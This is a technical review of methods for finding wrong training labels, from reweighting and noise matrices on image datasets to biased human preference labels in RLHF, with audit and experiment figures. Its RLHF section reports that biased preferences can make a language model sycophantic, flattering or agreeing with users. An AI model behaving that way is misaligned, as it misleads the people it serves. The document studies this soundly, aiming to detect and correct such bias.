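### Tests with corrupted labels

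Ren and colleagues tested their rule with 40% label noise on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, a similar set with 10 classes. In one test, the wrong labels were random and the method had 1,000 trusted images. In the other, every wrong label was "background", as if annotators had overlooked the object, and the method had 10 trusted images per class. The table gives accuracy on test images in per cent. The two tests used different networks, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

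| | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 46.6 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| All images, equal weights | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Equal weights, then further training on trusted images | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

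Ren and colleagues tested random weights, redrawn throughout training, that contain no information about the labels. On CIFAR-10 with random label errors, accuracy with these weights was within a percentage point of accuracy with learned weights. They suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser. High accuracy in this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the wrong labels.

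The background test is more informative. When 40% of the images in each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes are relabelled as the background class, about 78% of the images with that label are mislabelled. Learned weights beat random ones by 17 points on this test. But a much simpler method, stopping ordinary training early and then continuing on the 100 trusted images, reached 85.2% accuracy, only 1.5 points below learned weights. On CIFAR-100 it reached 55.2%, about 4 points below learned weights.

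With 15 trusted images in total, the rule's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about 2 points, and it stopped improving beyond about 100. Further training on the trusted images did much worse with 15 of them but caught up at around 1,000, so learned weights have the largest advantage when trusted items are scarce.

Developers of bilevel solvers often use a similar test, called data hyper-cleaning. They corrupt some training labels, usually in MNIST, and use a clean validation set to learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each training example. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared seven solvers this way in *QNBO*. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, all seven reached about 83% accuracy, in 0.8 to 44 seconds.

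The solvers' F1 scores differed much more, from 86.6 to 94.1. F1 combines precision and recall. Here it presumably measures how well the weights separate correct labels from wrong ones, since the scores are too high to be for the models' own predictions. If so, solvers that produce almost equally accurate models can differ considerably in how well they find wrong labels.

### Noise matrices and learned corrections

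When wrong labels follow a pattern, a program can try to learn the pattern and correct for it. Hendrycks and colleagues summarise the pattern in a noise matrix.

 

The entry $C_{ij}$ of this matrix is the probability that an example of true class $i$ has the label $j$. To estimate it, Hendrycks and colleagues train a classifier on the untrusted data, so that it learns to predict the labels, including their errors. They then run it on the trusted items of class $i$ and average the predicted probabilities to get row $i$ of the matrix.

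Next they train a second classifier to predict the true class. For an untrusted example, they multiply its predicted probabilities by the matrix before comparing them with the label. Suppose 20% of the 9s in a set of digits are labelled 4, and all the 4s are labelled correctly. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9 of being a 9 and 0.1 of being a 4, the probability of the label 4 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Because this is higher than 0.1, a wrong label of 4 pulls the classifier less strongly towards the wrong answer than it would without the matrix. The same numbers can also flag errors. If the image is labelled 4, the probability that it is really a 9 is 0.18/0.28, or 64%.

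With a noise matrix, a model can learn from labels that weighting would have to discard. If every 4 were labelled 9 and every 9 labelled 4, no weighting would help, but the matrix would show that the two labels had been swapped. Hendrycks and colleagues tested corruption strengths from 0 to 100% and averaged the error rates over the whole range. When 5% of CIFAR-10 was trusted and every mislabelled image in a class had the same wrong label, their method had an average error of 6.6%. Training on the trusted images alone gave 39.6%, and training on all the labels without correction gave 53.3%.

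The advantage can shrink when there is plenty of trusted data. On a task that assigns parts of speech to words in tweets, with random label errors and 25% of the data trusted, training with the noise matrix gave an average error of 15.5%, compared with 16.3% for training on the trusted data alone.

The main weakness of the matrix is that it has one row per class, so it treats all members of a class alike. Suppose half of the well-educated Hogwarts graduates are muggle-borns, and the Ministry rejected all the muggle-borns but none of the others. The matrix would record a 50% chance of wrongful rejection for every well-educated graduate and would not show that rejection depended on heritage.

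*Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2019) replaces the matrix with a small neural network that takes an example's features and given label and returns a soft label over all the classes. The main model trains on these soft labels for a few steps, and the correction network is then updated to reduce the main model's loss on the trusted items. Because the correction network's input includes the features, it could in principle learn that a rejection is suspect only for well-educated muggle-borns, provided the trusted items show this pattern.

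Zheng and colleagues compared their method with the noise matrix and with Meta-Weight-Net, which learns a function that converts an example's loss into a weight. That function cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from a difficult but correctly labelled one with the same loss. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The first three rows are averages over two kinds of artificial error and ten error levels, and the last is for real errors in the labels of clothing pictures.

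| | Meta-Weight-Net | Noise matrix | Correction network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0 | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Yahoo answers (text) | 60.2 | 68.0 | 73.7 |
| Clothing1M (real errors) | 73.7 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

The averages include very high error levels, where few correct labels remain for weighting to use, so they exaggerate its disadvantage in ordinary datasets. With the real errors, weighting did as well as the noise matrix, and the correction network was about 2 points better. That test used 50,000 clean images, far more than most people could check by hand. The artificial errors depend only on the true class, which is the assumption behind the noise matrix. This may explain why the correction network gained so little on CIFAR-10.

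*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) guides label correction with a noisy validation set, drawn from the same source as the training data, instead of trusted items. It reports correcting labels with 96.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% random errors. This is possible because at least 20% of each class still has the right label, and no single wrong label accounts for more than about 9%. A noisy validation set helps much less against systematic errors, because it contains them too.

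### Why alternating updates discard correct examples

Training a large model to completion after every change to the example weights takes too long, so most solvers alternate between small updates to the model and small updates to the example weights. Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, show that alternating can leave almost all the weight on a handful of examples.

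In one solver, each update multiplies an example's weight by a factor that increases with how well its gradient aligns with the trusted gradient, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The same examples keep gaining weight relative to the others if the model barely changes between updates. If two examples start with equal weights and one gains 10% on the other at every update, its weight is 117 times as large after 50 updates, even if both labels are correct.

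In the three-point dataset, the third example aligns best. This does little harm with full retraining. As the wrong first label loses weight, $\theta$ approaches 1, the trusted gradient shrinks towards zero, and the weights stop changing before the second example loses all of its weight. If $\theta$ lags behind, the trusted gradient stays large and weight keeps moving from the second example to the third.

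Ivanova and Ablin prove that if the model stays fixed and the weights converge, then in general the number of examples that keep a positive weight is at most the number of model parameters. This limit is of little use for large neural networks, because they often have more parameters than there are training examples. The theory also assumes a strongly convex training objective. The collapse does not depend on the multiplicative update, since it also occurred when Ivanova and Ablin used ordinary gradient descent on a different formula for the weights.

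They also tested a linear model on 8,000 MNIST images, 90% of them mislabelled. The result depended on the ratio of the weights' learning rate to the model's. For ratios between 0.1 and 100, the weights picked out the correct labels, and the model was nearly as accurate as one trained on only the 800 correctly labelled images. But training took about 1,000 times as long at a ratio of 0.1 as at 100. At much higher ratios, the weights collapsed, in some runs onto a single image.

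Accuracy fell when this happened, but not disastrously, because the model had already learned from many images before they lost their weight. A user who looked only at accuracy could therefore miss the collapse, but counting how many examples still have substantial weight would reveal it. Such weights would be useless for finding errors. Flagging the 7,999 images with zero weight would give a precision of 90%, which is the error rate of the whole set, so the enrichment would be 1. Ivanova and Ablin recommend a low learning rate for the weights, although this slows training, and suggest that this difficulty helps explain why people rarely use the method in practice.

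### When the network fits every label

A large network can learn to reproduce all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and the example weights then lose most of their effect. A model that fits every label exactly has zero training loss whatever the weights are. For example, a curve that passes through all three points of the small dataset has zero loss whether the wrong example has a weight of 0.01 or 0.33. Only a weight of exactly zero, a regulariser or early stopping would make a difference.

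The gradients also shrink as the network memorises the labels. If the probability that a two-class network gives to a wrong label rises from 0.1 to 0.99, the example's gradient shrinks by a factor of about 90, assuming its features stay the same. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 hides this because it magnifies whatever small differences remain. Ren and colleagues also assume that the trusted items belong to the training set. If the network memorises those items as well, their gradient disappears too.

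Computing the weights from the start of training partly avoids the problem, because it can keep the network from learning wrong labels. In the background test on CIFAR-10, accuracy with ordinary training dropped quickly after the first cut in the learning rate, as the network began to fit the errors, while accuracy with learned weights held steady until the end.

Ren and colleagues also checked the weights directly. They took a model halfway through training and computed weights for a batch of images it had not been trained on, some of them mislabelled. Most of the mislabelled images got a weight of zero. These conditions were favourable because the model could not have memorised the labels. An inspector would also need to know how many correctly labelled images got zero weight.

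### Larger models

Much research on bilevel solvers has tested label cleaning on MNIST with a linear model, which Liao and colleagues consider far from practical use. They tested label cleaning with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with BERT, a language model with more than 100 million parameters. Their solver uses implicit differentiation with a Kronecker-factored approximation to the curvature.

On ResNet-18, Liao and colleagues found that existing solvers reached a lower test loss in less time when they used the Kronecker-factored approximation. Recomputing the curvature only every tenth step cut the time per step from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds but raised the best test loss from 1.24 to 1.35. Even a loss of 1.24 is high, since guessing among ten classes gives 2.3, so these runs were far from producing a good classifier.

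Liao and colleagues also tested their method with BERT on three text datasets, training the last layer, the last seven layers or all twelve. Their method was the most accurate at every depth and took about as long as the alternatives. Conjugate gradients and other iterative solvers ran into memory limits or lost accuracy as the number of trainable layers grew. Training only the last layer, about 6% of the parameters, sometimes gave higher accuracy than training the whole model. Liao and colleagues attribute this to more stable gradient estimates. A model with fewer trainable parameters may also be less able to memorise wrong labels, which would keep the gradients of mislabelled examples large enough to change the example weights.

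## What a wrong label means in human preference data

Most labels discussed so far had a right answer, such as the digit in an image. Chatbot developers also train on labels whose right answer is harder to establish. They show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The prompt, the two responses and the person's choice form a preference pair.

Much of the research uses Anthropic-HH, Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) describes how the company built it. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowd workers asked a language model for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful of each pair. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm.

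### From comparisons to a language model

A reward model gives each response a score. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the reward margin is

$$m = r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-)$$

Here $m$ no longer stands for the number of trusted items. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the margin into the probability that a person prefers $y^+$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

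$$\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad \ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$$

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

The labels then shape the language model indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* that if people favour supportive and enthusiastic responses, the reward model may learn to favour overly agreeable ones, and the language model may become sycophantic. A pattern of wrong labels can therefore affect answers to prompts that nobody labelled.

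Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the DPO loss, which has the same form as the reward model's loss. In DPO, the score of a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. The calculation below therefore applies to DPO as well.

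### Flipping a pair and removing it

Suppose a labeller chose the worse response and the reward model has learned to agree, with margin $m$. Flipping the label swaps the two responses, so the margin becomes $-m$ and the loss changes by

$$-\log\sigma(-m) + \log\sigma(m) = \log\frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(-m)} = \log e^m = m$$

The gradient with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$ before the flip and $\sigma(m)$ after it. The change is

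$$\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$$

whatever the margin. Removing the pair takes the gradient from $-\sigma(-m)$ to 0, a change of only $\sigma(-m)$.

| Margin $m$ | Probability given to the label | Gradient change from flipping | Gradient change from removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.007 |

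At a margin of 3, flipping the label changes the gradient 21 times as much as removing the pair does. Judging by removal therefore makes a wrong pair look almost harmless once the model has fitted it. At a margin of −3, where the model still ranks the pair against its label, the two changes are nearly equal.

Flipping a pair and removing it both affect the model's parameters through the gradient of $m$ with respect to $\theta$. An influence function therefore estimates that flipping a pair changes the trusted loss by $1 + e^m$ times as much as removing it. The two estimates always have the same sign, so they identify the same pairs as harmful, but they can rank those pairs very differently because the factor depends on $m$.

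Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish between ten comparisons, each pairing a short, accurate answer with a long, inaccurate one, and labellers chose the long answer in eight of them. The fitted margin in favour of the long answer is $\log(8/2) = 1.39$, so removing each of the eight wrong labels changes the gradient by 0.2, while removing each of the two correct ones changes it by 0.8. A search for badly fitted labels would therefore find the correct ones first, as in the earlier case of five examples.

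When the trusted set also includes a comparison in which the short answer wins, removing one wrong pair and retraining lowers the trusted loss by 0.11, while flipping it lowers the loss by 0.41. Removing a correct pair raises the loss by 0.59. The sign of the effect again separates wrong labels from correct ones, and flipping makes the effect of a wrong label easier to see.

But flipping is not necessarily the better test, because the factor $1 + e^m$ also magnifies the scores of correct pairs. If an error in the influence estimate makes a correct pair with a margin of 5 look slightly harmful, the factor multiplies its score by about 150 and may put the pair near the top of the list.

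### Kinds of flawed preference label

**Slips** are mistakes that the labeller would probably admit on a second look. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from a conversation about date ideas. The user liked the idea of board games and asked for other activities. The labeller preferred a response that repeated the board games suggestion over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

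Random labelling errors weaken the preferences a reward model learns but do not reverse them, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. Liang and colleagues show that if a share $\eta$ of labels flips at random, the best-fitting probability that one response is preferred to the other moves from $P$ to $P + (1 - 2P)\eta$. If $P = 0.9$ for the better response and 20% of labels are flipped, its probability falls to 0.74, which is still higher than the other response's. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that the probabilities from trained reward models also moved towards 0.5 as more labels were flipped.

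**Shared biases** cause systematic errors. Min and colleagues describe length bias, a preference for longer responses regardless of quality, and sycophancy bias, a preference for responses that agree with or flatter the user. Unlike random slips, such biases can reverse the preference the model learns, as in the ten comparisons above.

Experiments with artificial noise can miss this danger. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added three kinds of noise to preference pairs: random flips, random choices that became less reliable when the responses were close in quality, and random errors in the scores. They trained a small language model on each version and found that all three kinds did similar harm at the same error rate. But none of them consistently favoured a feature such as length.

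**Lack of expertise** leads to wrong labels when a person cannot judge the responses. Min and colleagues give the example of people who must rate the summary of a text too long for them to read in full. Such labellers may be careful and consistent and still prefer a fluent summary to an accurate one. Min and colleagues study expertise only with a simulated labeller, and Yeh and colleagues do not list it among the causes they found, so neither shows how common these errors are.

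**Real disagreement** arises when people want different things from a response. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, one response to a travel question suggests shopping and the other suggests a zoo. Labellers also differ over whether the assistant should answer at once or ask a follow-up question first. In *Position*, a paper on whether human feedback reflects genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

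The Bradley-Terry model predicts some of this variation. If the true margin is 1, about 27% of labels will favour the less popular response even if nobody makes a mistake. Gao and colleagues generated one of their three kinds of noise in essentially this way and counted every minority choice as an error, although such choices are ordinary data under the Bradley-Terry model.

**Unstable preferences** vary within one person. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" scores of 87 and 54. There was hardly anything in the reply to "Hello" to like or dislike. The answer about Kanye could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind at the time.

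When the same person scored near-identical items twice in PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of the scores for prompts with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points. These figures describe ratings, so they do not convert directly into an error rate for preference pairs. Someone who scores a response 50 one day and 80 the next may prefer it to the alternative on both days.

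The raters' inconsistency doesn't simply average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

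### What the audits counted

Yeh and colleagues compared the labels in Anthropic-HH with the scores of eight leading reward models:

| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpful part | Harmless part | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

They describe the first two rows, just over 25% of the dataset, as having no or low agreement. This share is not an error rate, because in the second row at least one reward model agrees with the human labeller, and reward models have biases of their own.

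Three people then checked 160 of the pairs, 40 from each row. Unlike the original labellers, they could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Where no reward model agreed with the label and most of the checkers also rejected it, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of cases to slips. If this small sample is typical, clear slips in that group make up at most about 4.5% of the dataset. Where the checkers disagreed with one another, slips explained only 2% of cases. Nearly all the rest came from differing thresholds, differing criteria or questions of taste.

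In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 11 datasets with an algorithm that compares each label with the labels of similar texts. For the harmless part of Anthropic-HH, they first split each pair of conversations, labelling the preferred one "harmless" and the other "harmful". If both conversations are harmful, the split creates a wrong label even though the original comparison was right. The algorithm flagged 15.1% of the split labels, the highest share in any of the 11 datasets, and a classifier trained on them was 49.7% accurate, no better than chance. When Zhu and colleagues kept the pairs together, the algorithm flagged 5.4% of them.

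Even the lower figure counts suspected errors, because people did not check all the flags. An algorithm that relies on neighbouring labels will also tend to miss biases that the neighbours share. Zhu and colleagues add that ranking two harmful conversations, or two safe ones, can be a matter of opinion.

Chehbouni and colleagues applied an absolute standard instead. They read about 4,200 of the conversations that crowd workers had preferred in the harmless part and checked whether the model had refused the harmful request or explained the problem with it. Only 11.8% met this standard. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question, and 43.7% were harmful.

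The workers' task was to identify the more harmful response, so a worker who preferred nonsense to instructions for a crime did it correctly. These results therefore do not mean that 88% of the labels are wrong. But a language model trained on such choices may learn to give useless answers.

Min and colleagues asked people to check 100 pairs that an influence function had flagged, and 47 were mislabelled. The error rate in the whole dataset is probably lower, since the method had picked out those pairs as suspicious.

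The choice of standard can matter a lot, as in robot control. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the reward that defines success at the task, and found that 60% contradicted it in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper calls this noise, but random mistakes alone should not push the rate above 50%. Unless the samples were small, the people may have been judging something that the reward does not measure.

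### Where the estimate of 20 to 40% comes from

Papers on preference learning often state that 20 to 40% of preference labels are noisy. Liang and colleagues repeat the figure, citing Gao and colleagues and six other works, and later give a range of 20 to 30% on the authority of Gao and colleagues alone. Gao and colleagues did not measure the rate themselves. They compiled it from earlier papers, in a table that combines three kinds of labeller:

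- **people:** 19 to 37%, from a single source;
- **AI systems acting as labellers:** 15 to about 41%, on five datasets;
- **reward models:** 21 to 37%, on four datasets.

The figures for AI systems and reward models presumably show how often each one disagreed with human labels. If so, a reward model that predicts 73% of people's choices has a noise rate of 27%. Calculating noise this way assumes the human labels are correct, so it cannot show how many of them are wrong.

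The figure for people comes from work by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues in 2023 on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with the truth, such as experts' preferences, but do not say whose judgement counted as the truth on MT-Bench. If the figure measured disagreement between two raters, it would overstate the error rate, because two raters who each err independently in a share $e$ of cases disagree in a share $2e(1 - e)$. Disagreement of 19 to 37% would then mean that each rater is wrong in about 11 to 25% of cases.

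Liang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues for the often repeated claim that a 10% increase in noise can cut performance by 30%. Gao and colleagues measured performance as a win rate, which is how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model it started from. Going from 40% to 50% wrong labels lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 percentage points. Below 30% wrong labels, a rise of 10 points in the error rate lowered it by less than 10 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half of the comparisons. Gao and colleagues judged the responses with a reward model trained on the human labels, so any bias in those labels could also bias the win rates.

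### What trusted comparisons can define

A trusted comparison is a preference pair used as a trusted item. Trusted comparisons work for slips much as trusted items do for digits, because most people who read both responses closely will agree on which is better.

Trusted comparisons can also define a shared bias, provided that the people who check them do not have it. As in the hiring example, only items that the biased model gets wrong expose the bias. For length bias, these are pairs in which the shorter response is better. Min and colleagues suggest a set in which the preferred responses are concise. But if the shorter response wins in every trusted pair, a reward model can get them all right by preferring short answers, and the method may then flag labels that correctly favoured a longer response. Including some pairs in which the longer response is better would reduce this risk.

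When an annotator mislabels a comparison because they lack expertise, someone with that expertise needs to check it. A second crowd worker who can't judge the responses either may confirm the wrong label, which would then enter the trusted set.

When people really disagree, a trusted label records a decision about whose view counts. A developer might decide that the assistant should ask a follow-up question whenever a request is vague. Trusted comparisons can express that rule and help find labels that break it, but those labels are not mistakes. The developer could instead record that 70% of people prefer the first response. This defines a correct margin, $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, but then no individual label in the training set is wrong, including those from the 30% who prefer the second.

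Detecting unstable preferences requires asking the same person again. If an expert reverses the choice a week later, neither label is reliable enough for the pair to serve as a trusted item. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repetition cannot detect differences in interpretation, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check.

When both responses in a pair are bad, neither label expresses the right judgement, so flipping the label would not help. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so even a correctly labelled pair of harmful responses teaches the reward model which is worse, but not that both are unacceptable. Yeh and colleagues recommend giving labellers a "both are bad" option so that developers can leave such pairs out.

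## Experiments on finding flawed preference labels with trusted comparisons

Min and colleagues tested whether weight influence can find biased preference labels. They first added a known bias to part of Anthropic-HH, trained a reward model on the result and checked how well the influence scores picked out the altered labels. They then searched the original labels and had people judge the pairs that the method flagged.

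### Adding length and sycophancy bias

Each experiment used 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of the dataset. In the length experiment, Min and colleagues took 20% of the pairs and marked the longer response in each as preferred, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. In the sycophancy experiment, the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy. The researchers reversed the label if the preferred response's average score was lower by less than 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of labels.

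They fine-tuned the reward model from Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by training a small set of added parameters. The gradient for one pair still contained 42 million numbers, and the gradients for 100,000 pairs would have filled 15.6 terabytes. They compressed each gradient by shuffling its entries, multiplying each entry by +1 or −1 at random, and adding up the results in 65,536 bins. Because every gradient gets the same shuffle and signs, matching entries still contribute the same amount to the dot product of two compressed gradients. The random signs make most of the other products cancel, so the dot product stays close to the original. Combined with DataInf, this compression cut the storage to 24.4 gigabytes and hardly changed the AUC.

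The method used held-out pairs in place of trusted comparisons. In these pairs, the preferred response was the shorter or the less sycophantic one. The table compares the method with four baselines. Confidence ranks pairs by the probability the reward model assigns to the label, and entropy ranks them by how uncertain the model is. The other two measure how far a training pair is from the held-out pairs in the model's internal representation. The precision figures are calculated from the published error rates at the threshold that catches 80% of the reversed labels.

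| | Length: AUC | Length: precision | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 14.3% | 0.711 | 6.4% |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 8.1% | 0.585 | 4.7% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 7.8% | 0.533 | 4.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 7.5% | 0.533 | 4.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 7.2% | 0.560 | 4.4% |
| Random order | 0.500 | 6.6% | 0.500 | 4.2% |

Influence clearly beats the baselines, but an inspector would still have to check many pairs. To catch 787 of the 984 reversed length labels, they would have to check about 5,500 pairs, only one in seven of which would have a reversed label. For sycophancy, they would have to check more than half the dataset, and only one in 16 of the pairs they checked would have a reversed label. The enrichment is 2.2 for length and 1.5 for sycophancy.

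These figures treat every original label as correct. Some of the other flagged pairs probably contained real errors, so an inspector would find more errors than the table suggests. Precision is also higher near the top of the list. Averaged over all levels of recall, it was 23.7% for length and 12.1% for sycophancy.

### Someone had to know the bias in advance

No expert had checked the held-out pairs, so they were not trusted comparisons in the usual sense. For length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which a crowd worker had preferred the shorter response. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the preferred response had the lower sycophancy score. These labels came from the same kind of crowd worker as the training labels, and Min and colleagues used two language models to help choose both the labels to reverse and the pairs used to find them. The models' scores correlated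 at 0.56 with those of two researchers, whose scores correlated at 0.62 with each other.

People can choose pairs this way only if they already suspect the bias. The choice of pairs also determines which labels the method finds. When the researchers used pairs in which the longer response had won, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.202, so the reversed labels mostly ranked below the others.

Someone who knows that labellers favour long responses could flag every pair in which the longer response won, which would catch all the reversed length labels. Crowd workers preferred the longer response in 57% of the held-out pairs, and the number of reversed labels suggests a share of about 67% in the training data. At these rates, the rule would have an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 and a precision of 9 or 10%. That is better than all four baselines but worse than influence, so the gradients seem to carry information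 beyond length. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which response in each pair was more helpful, after showing them three examples. When each method flagged the same share of unaltered labels, influence caught 5.3 percentage points more of the reversed length labels than GPT-4o and 25.6 more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the leads were 14.8 and 11.9 points. Both models date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the 5-point lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence of how influence would compare with a current model.

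### Flipping the flagged labels and retraining

Min and colleagues then flipped the labels with the most harmful influence scores, trained a new reward model and measured how often its rankings of held-out pairs matched the labels. The table gives this accuracy in per cent. The combined columns are averages weighted by the number of pairs.

| Training labels | Shorter response preferred | Longer response preferred | Combined | Less sycophantic preferred | More sycophantic preferred | Combined |
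|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With added bias | 49.9 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 55.6 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| Half as many flips as reversed labels | 54.5 | 42.8 | 47.9 | 62.0 | 73.3 | 67.3 |
| As many flips | 59.4 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| One and a half times as many | 64.1 | 38.1 | 49.3 | 71.9 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Original labels | 58.5 | 41.8 | 49.0 | 62.6 | 74.0 | 67.9 |

After the label flips, accuracy rose by 14 and 16 points on the kind of pair used to choose them, and fell by 6 or 7 points on the opposite kind. The gains are probably overstated, because the same held-out pairs were used to choose the flips and to measure their effect.

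A more basic problem with the length results is that the combined accuracy is below 50% in every row, even with the original labels, which is worse than guessing. Flipping made the reward model favour shorter responses, but there is no sign that its scores became a useful measure of quality. The sycophancy results are more encouraging, although the improvement from 64.2% to 70.1% is only 19 more correct pairs out of 321.

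The model trained with the most flips did better on the reference pairs than one trained on the original labels. The researchers suggest that the flips also removed bias already in Anthropic-HH. Another possible explanation is that the extra flips introduced a bias towards short or neutral responses, which would fit the steady fall in accuracy on the opposite pairs.

### Errors in the original labels

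For the test on unaltered data, Min and colleagues trained on the original labels and took the 100 pairs scored as most harmful and 100 random pairs. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, chose the more helpful and honest response or declared a tie. They did not see the original labels, and the responses appeared in random order.

| | Label wrong | Label correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
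| Length: flagged pairs | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: random pairs | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: flagged pairs | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: random pairs | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The enrichment was 3.6 for length and 1.7 for sycophancy. In one flagged pair, a user asked whom to call when locked out of a car. The crowd worker had preferred a long answer about a jump-start app over a short one that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

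This test gives better evidence than the one with artificially reversed labels, because the errors are real. But the judges' own tastes could still affect their verdicts, even with the labels hidden. The search with the short reference pairs was meant to find labels that favoured long responses, so a judge who always picked the shorter response would also have called many of the flagged labels wrong. The judges were two authors who knew what the search was for, and experts who did not know would have made a stronger test.

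What counts as a labelling error is also unclear for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared preferred and rejected responses in three datasets, including Anthropic-HH. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so a label that favours agreement may be right.

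The survey covers only the very top of the ranking. If the random sample's 13% error rate held for all 15,000 labels in the length experiment, about 1,950 labels would be wrong, and the 47 confirmed errors would be about 2% of them.

### A simulated expert and a simulated non-expert

Min and colleagues also asked whether a few expert comparisons could teach a non-expert to label better. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The two labellers, Alice and Bob, were formulas that multiplied these four scores by different weights, added them up and picked the response with the higher total.

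Alice, the expert, had weights of 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she valued correctness and disliked verbosity. One of the five versions of Bob had weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. Suppose a short answer scores 2 points higher for correctness, but a long answer scores 2 points higher for complexity and 3 for verbosity. Alice prefers the short answer by 2.1 points, and this Bob prefers the long one by 13. On average, Bob's initial labels agreed with Alice's on 73% of the training pairs.

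The experiment then went as follows:

1. Bob labels 8,218 pairs, and a reward model trains on his labels.
2. Alice labels 432 other pairs.
3. Influence functions estimate how much each of Bob's labels raises or lowers the loss on Alice's pairs.
4. A program splits Bob's pairs at the median score into a harmful half and a helpful half.
5. A linear classifier learns to separate the two halves using the differences in the four scores, and its weights become Bob's new weights.

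Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 points, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2. When the researchers replaced influence with the two distance baselines, Bob's labelling got worse.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes a labeller inexpert. Alice and Bob have the same four scores for every response, so Bob can judge correctness as well as Alice can, and his only mistake is giving it the wrong weight. A real non-expert may not notice that an answer is wrong. The experiment also assumes that Bob has no scores for the responses in Alice's pairs. If he could score them, he could estimate her four weights directly from her 432 choices, without influence functions. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept and call for tests with people.

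### A small test on summaries

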